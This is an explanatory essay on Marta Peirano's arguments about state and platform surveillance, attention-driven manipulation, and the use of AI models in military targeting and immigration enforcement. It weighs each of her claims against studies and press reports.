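# Marta Peirano on surveillance, platform power and artificial intelligence

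## Who is Marta Peirano, and what is her critique about?

Marta Peirano (Madrid, 1975) is a Spanish journalist and essayist who writes about technology and power. She has a column in the newspaper *El País*, and her best-known book, *El enemigo conoce el sistema* ("The enemy knows the system", 2019), is about how online platforms watch and manipulate people. A platform is an online service, such as a search engine or a social network, whose owner sets the rules for its users.

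She came to the subject from free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. Werkleitz's *Marta Peirano*, a short biography from a German media-art organisation, describes her as a long-time advocate of free software and online privacy who wants critical infrastructure to be radically decentralised. According to Hay Festival's *Against climate feudalism* (2023), she co-directed Copyfight, a free culture project, and co-founded two Berlin groups, Hacks/Hackers and Cryptoparty. Hacks/Hackers brings journalists and programmers together, and Cryptoparty is one of many open meetings where volunteers teach encryption.

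Alongside this work, Peirano helped found the culture sections of the daily *ADN* and the online newspaper *eldiario.es*, where, according to CCCB Lab's *Marta Peirano*, she became head of Culture and Technology and later deputy editor. Although she criticises state surveillance, she has also belonged to a cyberdefence working group at Spain's Centre for Advanced Studies in National Defence.

Her first book in this line, *El rival de Prometeo* (2009), is about famous automata. *El pequeño Libro Rojo del activista en la Red* ("The little red book of the online activist", 2015) is an introduction to cryptography. *El enemigo conoce el sistema* followed in 2019, and *Contra el futuro* (2022) extended the argument to the climate crisis.

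Peirano's later books share a subject, the link between technology and power. In March 2026 she told El hilo, a Latin American news podcast, that this link was one of her great obsessions, and described it as the use of technology "to watch, control, manipulate and destroy communities". When Ramos (2023) asked her about it for the Peruvian newspaper *La República*, she answered more broadly and calmly that people use technologies and infrastructures to exercise power over groups, large or small. Her examples ranged from a husband or wife who spies on the family to a government that monitors its population. On this definition a phone is neither good nor bad in itself, and what matters is who can use it on whom.

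She gives the same answer to people who call her a Luddite, after the English workers who smashed the machines that were destroying their trades. She told El hilo that the charge amuses her because she has given her whole life to technology. She watched brilliant hackers and free software developers build things to benefit as many people as possible, and she thinks the internet, as a collective and decentralised project, turned out well. She objects that a handful of companies have taken it over, so much so that people say "technology" when they mean Instagram or Google. This answers the charge that she dislikes machines, but whether she is right about the companies depends on the evidence for each claim. The original Luddites objected to what particular machines did to particular people, so her position may be closer to theirs than those who use the word as an insult realise.

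### What Snowden disclosed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a computer specialist who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), met the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the film-maker Laura Poitras in Hong Kong and gave them secret documents on the agency's surveillance programmes. Barton Gellman of *The Washington Post* also received material. Peirano retells the two disclosures that mattered most to her. One was PRISM, a programme through which the NSA and the FBI obtained emails, searches, photographs, messages and files from the big internet companies. A leaked slide showed when the companies had joined: Microsoft in 2007, Yahoo in 2008, Google and Facebook in 2009, and Apple in 2012. The other disclosure was that telephone companies, including Verizon, were giving the government records of their customers' calls.

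Peirano writes that the internet companies had given the agencies access to their servers. The companies denied that anyone had direct access, and her own account of Yahoo, which resisted and lost in court in August 2008, suggests that at least some of the access was compelled. This makes little difference to her argument, because a state can demand whatever a company has stored, whether or not the company is willing. As she puts it, the only way to protect users' data is not to have them, but these companies depend on that data for their business.

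This sort of cooperation is older than the internet. Peirano cites Project SHAMROCK, in which three American telegraph companies passed messages to the NSA and its predecessor from 1945 until the Senate intervened in 1975. At the project's height, the NSA could collect and analyse 150,000 messages a month. In her view, Snowden changed how people saw the new services. They had taken free email, storage and messaging as gifts from generous companies. She told El hilo that in 2013 they discovered these services were among the "long tentacles" of the US defence department and its allied intelligence agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

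President Obama reassured the public that the internet programme did not apply to US citizens or to people living in the United States. Peirano answers that this would be little comfort even if it were true, since about 80 per cent of the users concerned lived elsewhere. American law gave those users, including Europeans, far weaker protection, and the scandal in Washington was that the NSA had spied on Americans.

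### The little red book

The 2015 book is a practical answer to all this. Its subtitle describes it as cryptography for newsrooms, whistleblowers, activists, dissidents and "human persons in general", and it teaches them to encrypt email, erase searches and scatter the traces their devices leave. Snowden wrote the foreword, his first for any book, according to Hay Festival's *Marta Peirano in conversation with Alejandro Santos* (2020). He mainly addresses journalists, arguing that a source should not have to teach a reporter security, just as a patient should not have to remind a doctor to change gloves.

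Greenwald had needed that lesson. In December 2012 Snowden, writing anonymously, asked him for his public key. In the encryption system PGP, each user has a public key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and a private key, which is the only way to unlock it. Snowden could not write to Greenwald safely without his public key, but Greenwald did not know what one was. He ignored the request, then a written tutorial, then a video for beginners, and nearly lost the story. Poitras already had a key because border agents had stopped and searched her dozens of times. By then she also left her phone at home and kept sensitive material on a computer with no network card.

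Peirano compares this with a case that ended worse. In 2011 the British film-maker Sean McAllister was in Damascus interviewing opponents of the Assad regime, and he used his phone and sent text messages without protection. Security agents arrested him and took his computer, phone and camera. One of his contacts, a young dissident who used the pseudonym Kardokh, threw away his own phone and fled to Lebanon. Another, Omar al-Baroudi, was less lucky. His face was in the footage and, a colleague said, his number was in McAllister's address book.

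In the book, Peirano insists on free software because outsiders can check its code. She compares a secure messaging program with secret code to a farm that advertises organic vegetables behind a wall and barbed wire. The farmer may be honest, but customers have no way to find out. Peirano calls even the failure of Cryptocat, a free program for encrypted chat, the perfect demonstration of her point. The program generated keys that were too short, which exposed seven months of users' chats, and the security expert Steve Thomas wrote a tool that could break a conversation in two hours. But Thomas found the flaw because he could read the code, and the programmer admitted it and repaired it.

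She is partly right. Open code let an outsider find the fault, and a company with closed code might have kept quiet about a similar one. But the code had been open for all of those seven months, and that protected nobody until someone competent checked it. The Cryptocat story doesn't fully support her claim that Linux, the free operating system, is "the only possible option" when life and liberty depend on software.

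### "Why do they watch me, if I am nobody?"

In a 2015 TEDx talk, *¿Por qué me vigilan, si no soy nadie?*, Peirano addressed the common claim that ordinary people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. The talk has had over four million views on YouTube. Grupo BCC's *Marta Peirano* summarises her as saying that phones and algorithms automatically collect data about everyone, on a far larger scale than the Stasi, the East German secret police, ever did, and that the next authoritarian regime could misuse them.

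The answer to the question in the title is that you can be watched without anyone having picked you out. A phone operator has to know roughly where a phone is to deliver a call, and it has to know who is calling whom. These facts are metadata, meaning data about a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what anyone said. If the operator logged a phone's position every five minutes, it would have 288 entries after a day and about 105,000 after a year. Someone could learn a great deal from them without listening to a call. The place where the phone is at night is probably the owner's home, and the place where it is on weekday mornings is probably work. Two phones that are often in the same place overnight suggest a couple. A call to a clinic, a long call to a sister straight afterwards and weekly visits to the clinic's address suggest an illness.

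Some of these guesses will be wrong, since the visitor to the clinic may be its electrician. But more records, including those of other people's phones, narrow the possibilities, which is why Snowden emphasizes accumulation in his foreword to the 2015 book. He writes that enough metadata can reveal an entire network of human relationships, and that recording it has become cheap enough for practically any government. Encryption does not solve this, because many tools protect the content of a message well but leave the metadata exposed, including the subject line of an email.

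Peirano adds a similar example based on purchases rather than communications. The American retailer Target looked for combinations of products that pregnant customers tend to buy. She quotes Charles Duhigg's article in *The New York Times*, in which Jenny Ward, a 23-year-old from Atlanta, buys cocoa-butter lotion, a large bag, zinc and magnesium supplements and a blue rug, and so has an 87 per cent chance of being pregnant and due in late August. Ward was a hypothetical shopper, so the 87 per cent illustrates the method and is not a measured result. Peirano also says that Target can detect a teenager's pregnancy before the girl herself knows, which is hard to reconcile with a list of signs that includes supplements people buy once they do know. The more important point still holds: each purchase is trivial, but the combination reveals something the customer never told the shop.

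Records that a company collects to sell things can also give a government power over its citizens. In the United States the FBI could demand customer records with a "national security letter", which needs no judge's approval and forbids the company to tell the customer. The records also remain when a government changes or turns on its citizens. Peirano's example in the book is Gaddafi's Libya, which hired European firms to spy on its people and "neutralise" dissidents before they reached the street. Someone of no interest to the authorities today may join a strike next year, and the file will already exist. This argument is about risk and does not depend on anyone misusing the data now. How much it should worry a given person depends on how long the records last and how well courts restrain those who want them, which varies by country.

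Her second argument is that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Discussing the talk in La Marea's *Con la crisis climática, las fronteras serán muy fluidas y podrán vigilar* in 2019, she compared the present to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know when the guard is looking and therefore discipline themselves. She added that platforms work hard to make their surveillance seem banal, a private matter "between Facebook and you". These two points are in tension, because a panopticon works by making inmates feel observed, and people who have stopped noticing the surveillance have no reason to hold back. For them the danger is what others can later do with the file, so her critique has to rest mainly on the first argument.

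### The enemy and the system

The title of the 2019 book comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a teacher of German in Paris, set out rules for military ciphers, one of which still bears his name. Petitcolas writes in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that the security of a cipher system must rest only on the choice of its keys, and that its users should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Designs leak and armies capture machines, and changing a key is much cheaper than giving every unit a new machine. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the rule to the maxim "the enemy knows the system".

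Peirano adds "pero nosotros no" ("but we do not"), a phrase that also appears in Penguin Random House's description of *El enemigo conoce el sistema*. Rodrigo Petronio, who reviewed the book for a guide to new Spanish titles, explains that the people who create the system do not share the keys with the people who use it, so the creators are always the enemy. For Shannon, the enemy is an outsider, and the user is safe because the user holds the key. In Peirano's version, the enemy built the system, and the public lives in it without knowing how it works. Nothing in cryptography implies this, and one can accept Kerckhoffs's rule while thinking well of Google. But the rule and the farm with the barbed wire share a root in the idea that a system deserves trust only if strangers can inspect it.

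The twist also helps with a difficulty that José María Muñoz Terrón, of the University of Almería, finds in the Snowden affair: the same people demand transparency from the state and secrecy for themselves. Kerckhoffs's rule already combines the two by making a system's design public and keeping its key private. Peirano accuses platforms of doing the reverse, keeping their workings secret and exposing their users. She told La Marea that platforms benefit because people discuss the internet in words that marketing departments supplied. "The cloud" makes people imagine a kind of ether, when their data sit on somebody's machines.

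Two terms describe the business behind those machines. The attention economy is the market in which services compete for people's time and sell access to it, mostly to advertisers. Surveillance capitalism is the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for making money by collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it. CCCB Lab calls Peirano's 2019 book an essay on surveillance capitalism, and Petronio notes the affinity with Zuboff. In *Privacidad en un mundo digital*, the academic Turégano Mansilla (2021) lists the book beside essays by David Lyon and Frank Pasquale.

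Both women hold that collecting data is the business itself, not a by-product of it. Asked whether social networks are built to be addictive, Peirano told La Marea that they are, but that their real purpose is to extract data and "addiction is only a tool" for getting it. She came to this view through encryption and the Snowden files, so her critique included the state from the start. The 2015 book describes how shops and websites profile their customers, then turns to the intelligence agencies, remarking that all this is capitalism, "but now we know that there is also conspiracy".

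## How does she say platforms turn attention into control?

*El enemigo conoce el sistema* has seven parts: addiction, infrastructure, surveillance, algorithm, revolution, business model and manipulation. CCCB Lab condenses them into one line of argument, which runs from people hooked on their phones, through the companies that mine their data, to a tool for controlling the masses. Martínez Rosell (2021), reviewing the book for the philosophy journal *SCIO*, and Microsiervos (2019), a Spanish technology blog, both go through it topic by topic. Laid end to end, the parts look like this:

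| Part | What goes in | What comes out | One of her cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Attention and a stream of small rewards | Hours in front of a screen | The flavour industry |
| Infrastructure | Whatever people send and fetch in those hours | Traffic on a few companies' cables and servers | Data centres in Virginia |
| Surveillance | That traffic, plus readings from phone sensors | A record of where people go and what they do | Palantir, a data-analysis company |
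| Algorithm | The record | Rankings, and decisions about people | YouTube's recommendations |
| Revolution | Free code, free writing, copied music | Services that companies own | Napster |
| Business model | Records and rankings | Profiles for sale | Facebook |
| Manipulation | A profile and a political message | A changed belief or vote | Cambridge Analytica |

"Revolution" fits least well because it adds no step of its own. It is a history of how free software, file-sharing and blogs ended up feeding commercial platforms, and it explains why people went along with the other steps.

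Peirano claims both that platforms can watch almost everyone and that watching lets them change what people believe. These claims need different evidence, so a reader can accept the first and doubt the second.

### Rewards that come unpredictably

Peirano begins with the food industry. In the opening pages, which Penguin Random House released as an extract, she writes that four companies make the smells and flavours of almost everything in the shops. Their additives are usually between 1 and 5 per cent of a product, but they change how the whole product tastes. She writes that human beings evolved to cope with scarcity, so the brain rewards sugar with dopamine and stores the memory for next time. When sugar is everywhere, people don't know how to stop eating it. The industry looks for the "bliss point", the psychophysicist Howard Moskowitz's name for the mixture that gives the most pleasure.

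Petronio says Peirano compares the internet and social networks to a Skinner box. The psychologist B. F. Skinner put an animal in a cage with a lever that released food. If every press produced food, the animal gave up fairly soon after the supply stopped. If food came after an unpredictable number of presses, the animal pressed fast and kept going long after the food had run out. Pulling down a feed to refresh it works on a similar schedule, since there may be something new or nothing at all. The comparison with food understates her case, because eaters eventually get full, while an endless feed has no natural stopping point.

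Part of this has good experimental support. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and paid some of them to use social media less for three weeks. Those people kept using it less after the payments stopped, as one would expect of a habit. Others got a tool for setting their own daily limits and cut their use by about 16 per cent, although nothing forced them to. From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

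That is a lot of unwanted scrolling, but it isn't clinical addiction. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, asked American Instagram users whether they felt addicted and checked them for symptoms. About 18 per cent felt at least somewhat addicted, and 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Palacios Ramírez and Rodes García (2026), in *Adicciones tecnológicas, tecnologías adictivas*, examine how people have come to explain the effects of digital life in terms of addiction.

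Some of the physiological claims that accompany the argument are unsupported or false. Martínez Rosell repeats that the average attention span fell from twelve seconds in 2000 to eight, one second less than a fish's. The figure spread through a 2015 Microsoft marketing report, and nobody has found research that supports it. She also writes that neurological studies find no neuronal activity between unlocking a phone and locking it again, which is impossible in a living person.

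American juries have gone further than the psychologists. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The Los Angeles verdict supports Peirano's argument about design, because the jury blamed the product and not only what other users had posted. But it concerns one person's injuries and doesn't show how common such injuries are.

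### Who owns the cables and the servers

Peirano thinks that whoever owns the infrastructure behind online services (cables, antennas, servers and data centres) has power over everyone who depends on it. In her 2022 working paper, *Hacia una nueva ilustración digital europea*, she writes that telephone companies such as Telefónica and France Telecom used to lay submarine cables together and treated them as a public service, even after privatisation. Then Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft took the lead. She lists twenty cables for Google, which owns six of them outright. Meta part-owns fifteen and buys capacity on another, while Amazon and Microsoft have five each, some of them only as customers. She says these companies use 64 per cent of the world's bandwidth.

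A company that owns a cable can set prices, favour its own traffic and choose where the cable lands, but it can't read an encrypted message that passes through. Martínez Rosell reports from the book that 70 per cent of the world's traffic data goes through Fairfax County, Virginia, and that operators there have to read the traffic to direct it. But a machine needs only the address on each packet to direct traffic. It is also safer to treat the 70 per cent as a slogan than as a measurement, because neighbouring Loudoun County has long used the same number to advertise itself.

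Peirano told La Marea that the network is designed for control and for recording data, not for efficiency. Her own paper gives a more ordinary motive, that the companies build cables to speed up connections between their data centres. She also claims in the paper that recommendation algorithms are in effect replacing TCP/IP, the protocols that cut data into packets and find them a route. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a recommendation decides which video someone sees and TCP/IP then delivers it. But if she means that rankings now influence what people read more than routing ever did, she is surely right.

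Her strongest case is the cloud. In 2019 she told La Marea that Amazon Web Services hosted 46 per cent of the Western world, with Microsoft far behind. That figure is close to Gartner's estimate at the time of Amazon's share of rented computing infrastructure, which is much smaller than the internet. She also said that Amazon's shop was a front for the cloud, its real business. The cloud brought in about an eighth of Amazon's revenue that year and more than 60 per cent of its operating profit. Synergy Research Group, which counts a wider range of cloud services, gave Amazon about a third of the market in 2019 and 29 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, when Microsoft had 20 per cent and Google 13. Amazon's lead has shrunk, but the dependence that worries her remains, with these three American companies holding about three fifths of the market.

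US courts have split on whether such size is illegal. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, where it handled around 90 per cent of queries and paid Apple and others billions to be the default search engine. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had also built illegal monopolies in the technology for selling advertisements on websites. Mehta's remedy, in September 2025, was mild by comparison. Google had to share some search data with rivals and give up exclusive deals, but it kept its browser, Chrome.

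In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer and competition regulator, had not proved that the company currently held a monopoly in social networking. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. Most of the rest went on videos from strangers, where Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. This is a problem for any account in which a few firms divide the public's attention without competing for it, but less of a problem for Peirano's chapter on addiction, since firms competing for the same hours have a strong reason to make their feeds harder to leave.

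### From records to profiles

Surveillance starts when people accept terms that few of them read in exchange for free maps, storage and email. In Martínez Rosell's summary, Peirano calls this exchange the gateway to "digital feudalism" and says it gave the big companies the location of 80 per cent of the world's smartphones. Phones also collect data through GPS, Bluetooth, the camera and the microphone.

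There is strong evidence that platforms watch people. The FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to explain what they did with data, and its staff concluded in 2024 that they had carried out "vast surveillance", including of people who had never signed up. Peirano told La Marea that cheap home cameras give Amazon hundreds of billions of eyes, which would be at least two dozen for every person alive. That is an exaggeration, but in 2023 the FTC did accuse Ring, Amazon's camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and Ring paid $5.8 million to settle. The evidence of spying through microphones is weaker. Researchers at Northeastern University tested more than 17,000 Android apps in 2018 and found none secretly recording sound, though a few sent out recordings of the screen.

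Algorithms use the record to make decisions. According to Microsiervos, Peirano complains that they relieve the people who run them of responsibility, whether a bank is refusing a loan or a hospital is choosing who gets a transplant. She also says that recommendations keep people in closed circles, above all on YouTube. Research gives this second claim less support. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans. They found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful opinions and often subscribed to the channels, and that YouTube seldom recommended such videos to anyone else.

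The part about revolution goes back to the people who thought they were building something else. Peirano harshly criticises the publisher Tim O'Reilly, a champion of open source, and according to Martínez Rosell she casts him and Steve Jobs as "toxic" visionaries. Peirano includes herself among those who were taken in. She told La Marea that when Google offered free blogs through Blogger, "we bloggers" were working for Google without pay. This is a judgement about who gained from the early web, which no experiment could settle. Microsiervos, which covers the same ground with more affection, lists file-sharing among the subjects where readers may disagree with her.

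The companies sell this data, or sell access to the people it describes. Data brokers, firms that trade in personal records, offer addresses, marital status, religious beliefs, favourite restaurants and drug use. A general law has covered these records in Europe since 2018, so Martínez Rosell's claim that they freely escape data-protection rules is too strong there. However, Peirano's working paper says regulators lack the staff and access to enforce the law.

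### Whether the messages work

Peirano separates propaganda from disinformation. In Petronio's account, propaganda uses the media in dubious ways to convince people of a message, while disinformation invents the message itself to frighten and confuse people until they embrace its dogmas for relief. She traces both back to Goebbels. On The Digital Deal Podcast, she argued that a campaign can now send each voter a different message while everyone believes they are seeing the same one. Previously, a politician with a toxic campaign had to convince a whole country with one message, which people could argue about in public. Journalists and courts can't hold anybody to account for messages they never see.

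This is the best part of the manipulation argument, and it would hold even if the messages persuaded nobody. *Towards a holistic perspective on personal data and the data-driven election paradigm* similarly argues that asking only "Does it work?" overlooks practices such as a campaign app in India that requests access to the camera and microphone, or automated calls in Canada meant to keep voters at home.

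Peirano thinks platforms can turn attention into control, and her main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A Cambridge researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect data about the users' friends as well. Counting those friends is probably why The New Republic's *How Political Campaigns Are Messing With Your Mind* gives a figure of up to 87 million people, while *Pseudo-public political speech* gives about 200,000. The company then scored people on five personality traits, including neuroticism. According to The MIT Press Reader's *How Data-Fueled Neurotargeting Could Kill Democracy*, it tested frightening messages on people with high neuroticism scores and compared the results. In an essay for Eurozine, Peirano likens this to hacking voting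 machines in swing states, because both target the weakest link.

Officials confirmed that Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, but not that it had the powers attributed to it. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its privacy promises, and later that year found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the users whose data it harvested. In October 2020, after Peirano's book had come out, the UK Information Commissioner closed a three-year investigation, which found that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. The company's claim to hold thousands of data points on every American adult may have been exaggerated, and its own staff had worried about the gap between the sales talk and the work. The investigation found no involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

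Bennett and Lyon (2019), in *Data-driven elections*, had already warned that the common belief that the side with the better data wins is part myth and part reality. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, measured how much more persuasive messages become when they are tailored to the recipient. In one of their studies, tailored messages worked about 70 per cent better than the alternatives. But the effect of any single message was small, and matching people on more than one characteristic brought no further gain. If that holds generally, campaigns that build a psychological profile of every voter would mostly be wasting their money.

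Advertisements are only part of what people see, and the feed might do more over time. The largest tests came from a collaboration between academics and Meta around the 2020 US election:

- Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some users a feed in order of time instead of the usual ranking. The experiment lasted three months and covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the plain feed spent much less time on the platforms. Their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change.
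- Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,000 users, again for three months. They measured eight attitudes and found no effect on any.

The plain-feed experiment comes close to testing Peirano's whole argument that platforms turn attention into control. The ranking held people's attention, as she says, but removing it did not change their opinions. However, the experiment lasted only three months, and the participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds.

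More recent studies of X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, had 1,256 users install a browser extension during the 2024 campaign. For ten days it moved posts full of partisan hostility up or down the feed. Users shown more hostility felt colder towards the other party, and those shown less felt warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved some opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back.

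So feeds can change some attitudes a little, at least on some platforms. That matters when a platform has hundreds of millions of users, but it is far from being able to persuade each voter individually and win their vote. Peirano sees a clear correlation between Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for free but limited internet access, and the damage done by disinformation, which in Myanmar helped lead to genocide. UN investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for those spreading hatred there. But Myanmar is a different case, because Facebook was practically the whole internet for many people there, while voters in richer countries have other sources of information.

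Reviewers disagreed about this part of the book. Microsiervos praised its range and notes and called it an excellent manual for recognising the tricks, but left open whether Cambridge Analytica could do all it claimed. The reviewer wrote that people still go and vote in person, and are probably less like guinea pigs than the book suggests. Petronio mentions online reviews that dismissed the book as *manipulacionista*, roughly meaning that it sees manipulation everywhere. He disagrees because a critical book naturally magnifies the bad side of its subject. This is a fair defence of the book's tone, but not of its claim about votes, which depends on how large the effect was.

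### The forecast of 2023

In November 2023 Peirano told Ramos that a cycle was closing. She noted that Google was on trial and that prosecutors from 41 states were suing Meta over children's mental health. She called it "evident" that the time of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter was ending, and said ChatGPT's was beginning.

So far, this has been wrong for Meta. By the company's own count, about 3.2 billion people a day used its services at the end of 2023, and nearly 3.6 billion did two years later. Its annual revenue rose from $135 billion to about $201 billion over the same period. Congosto, writing about Spain, describes social platforms as the main place where people create and dispute public narratives.

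Peirano was closer to right about Twitter. A writer in Telos (2025) remembers it as the one central forum and describes its former users as a diaspora, scattered among forums, short videos and video-game chats. Peirano had noticed part of this shift, and said on the podcast that most political campaigning had moved to Telegram and to groups of parents and school associations on WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

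## What does she say AI changes?

Peirano told Ramos in 2023 that ChatGPT's time was beginning. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Peirano called it a more specialised form of platform capitalism, and did not mean that the platforms' business was over. OpenAI offers something useful for little or no money, learns what people do with it and profits from that knowledge. Paying doesn't prevent this, she said, because the company keeps subscribers' data too.

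She expected the new AI services to go further than the old platforms. Their makers want them to be the interface people use for everything, from banking to medical care to work, like the ring that rules the others in *The Lord of the Rings*. A chatbot also keeps people's "most intimate thoughts", whereas earlier platforms kept their communications.

The first prediction has held up well. OpenAI has since let other companies put their apps inside ChatGPT, released a web browser built around it and, in January 2026, announced a health service that can connect to medical records. On intimate thoughts, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), whose team included OpenAI staff, classified only 1.9 per cent of a sample of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. But with people sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, that share comes to nearly 50 million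 daily.

She was mostly right about the data as well. OpenAI trains its models on the conversations of ordinary users, including subscribers, unless they switch this off. By default, it doesn't train on those of business customers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted a similar rule in 2025 and keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training. Courts can also demand these records. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, judges ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with the names removed.

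In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on American users of the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. It says that advertisers don't see conversations or influence answers, although the topic of a conversation helps to decide which advertisement appears. OpenAI is therefore selling access to its users, as Facebook does, rather than their data. Meta had already gone further. Since December 2025 it has used what people tell its AI assistant to personalise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the European Union or Britain. Anthropic promised in 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements, so the business Peirano describes is common but not inevitable.

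She also expects AI to weaken social movements. She told Ramos that people with a voice that listens to them won't need a million followers, and will lose the large groups in which those movements organise. The evidence for this is thin. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and socialised less, but this may be because lonely people use it more.

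In that interview she worried most about AI-generated pornography, which was already a problem. Boys in Spain had used AI to make pornographic images of dozens of classmates, some of them eleven years old. She argued that such images degrade the girls even when everyone knows they are fake. She also said that 99 per cent of synthetic content is non-consensual pornography. Surveys have found similar figures for deepfake videos, but not for AI-generated content as a whole, most of which is harmless text.

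### From piles of data to real time

Peirano told El hilo that for years governments and technology companies mostly accumulated surveillance data, and algorithms used some of it to sell advertisements and later propaganda. By March 2026 she thought the same infrastructure could interpret events as they happen and act on them, and that this "changes everything".

Her main example is the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, whom US forces seized in Caracas in January 2026. A government might have data from a few streets of a city, such as traffic lights, number plates, moving phones and payments. At first these records don't fit together, because one office keeps PDFs, another photocopies, another maps or recordings. Palantir, an American company founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, converts them into a form that an analyst can search in one place. The analyst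 then has far too much to read. A team might need a month to work out that someone has passed through a street or probably lives in a particular building. A language model can process the records as they arrive and suggest the answer quickly enough for soldiers to use it.

Peirano's account of what a model could do is clear, but it is less clear that Claude did it in Caracas. She said that the US government had confirmed this. Christou (2026) reports in *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* that the claim came from anonymous sources cited in *The Wall Street Journal*. The Defense Department did not comment, and Anthropic declined to say whether the claim was true. Nobody explained what Claude had done, which could have been anything from processing PDFs to piloting drones.

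Peirano also tries to deduce that Claude was used. She reasons that officials describe analysing data in real time, that only an AI model can do this, and that Claude was the only one they had. The last step has some support, since *Pentagon Gives A.I. Company an Ultimatum* (Barnes and Frenkel, 2026) describes Anthropic as the only AI company then operating on classified military systems. The middle step is weak, because armies were using other kinds of software to find targets before they had language models. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants by scoring data about them. The speed of the Caracas raid does not prove much either, because General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that intelligence agencies had spent months learning how Maduro moved, where he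 lived and what he ate.

There is more evidence about AI's use in Iran, which the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026. *Anthropic vs Pentagono* (Ciacci, 2026) cites CBS News and *The Wall Street Journal* for the claim that Claude processed data and summarised intelligence documents during the first waves of strikes, though the sources are again unnamed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had published no findings by late November.

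The number of targets supports Peirano's point about speed. But she describes the system as "seeing the world in real time", and if those officials are right about Minab, people were instead acting very fast on outdated information, which may be more dangerous.

### The boomerang effect

Peirano told El hilo that any technology used to violate rights abroad is later used to violate them in the country it came from. She calls this the boomerang effect and traces it to colonialism, when governments catalogued people "almost as if they were plants" and then did the same to their own citizens, starting with minorities. She says this happens because "the crime does not define the victim, it defines the perpetrator". In her view, a government that uses such a tool changes its own values, and afterwards it still has the tool and can always find more people it dislikes.

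The idea goes back at least to Aimé Césaire and Hannah Arendt, writing around 1950. Peirano's 2019 book describes how the United States developed sensors to detect movement in Vietnam and then reused them on the Mexican border. Alfred McCoy's *Policing America's Empire* (2009) shows how Ralph Van Deman, an army officer who had run intelligence files in the occupied Philippines, went on to build the military intelligence service that watched Americans during the First World War. Coyne and Hall's *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018) offers a more ordinary explanation, which doesn't require anyone's values to change. People who learn these methods abroad return and take jobs at home, and the equipment already exists.

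Peirano's claim that it has "always" happened is too strong. People found these examples by looking for tools that returned, and tools that never did are harder to notice. Much of the technology in her own 2019 argument also moved in the opposite direction, since companies built it to sell things to people at home, and armies and police took an interest later.

Her present-day example is American immigration enforcement. Palantir has a program called Elite that, she says, draws heat maps of places where many deportable people are likely to be, such as a factory or a block of cheap flats. Agents raid the place, stop whoever comes out and hold a phone to their faces to check them against a list. Some turn out to be US citizens, whom she compares to dolphins caught in fishing nets. Her claim about citizens is well supported. In October 2025 the news organisation ProPublica counted more than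 170 citizens whom immigration agents had held.

But Peirano also says "we know" that Claude helps to choose the places, and she gives no source. The news site 404 Media, which revealed Elite in January 2026, described it as a Palantir map of possible targets, with a score for how likely each person was to live at an address. The partnership that Palantir announced with Anthropic and Amazon in November 2024 was for defence and intelligence agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out the raids, is a law-enforcement agency in a different department. Peirano's claim is therefore an inference, though an easy one to make because Palantir works for all of these agencies.

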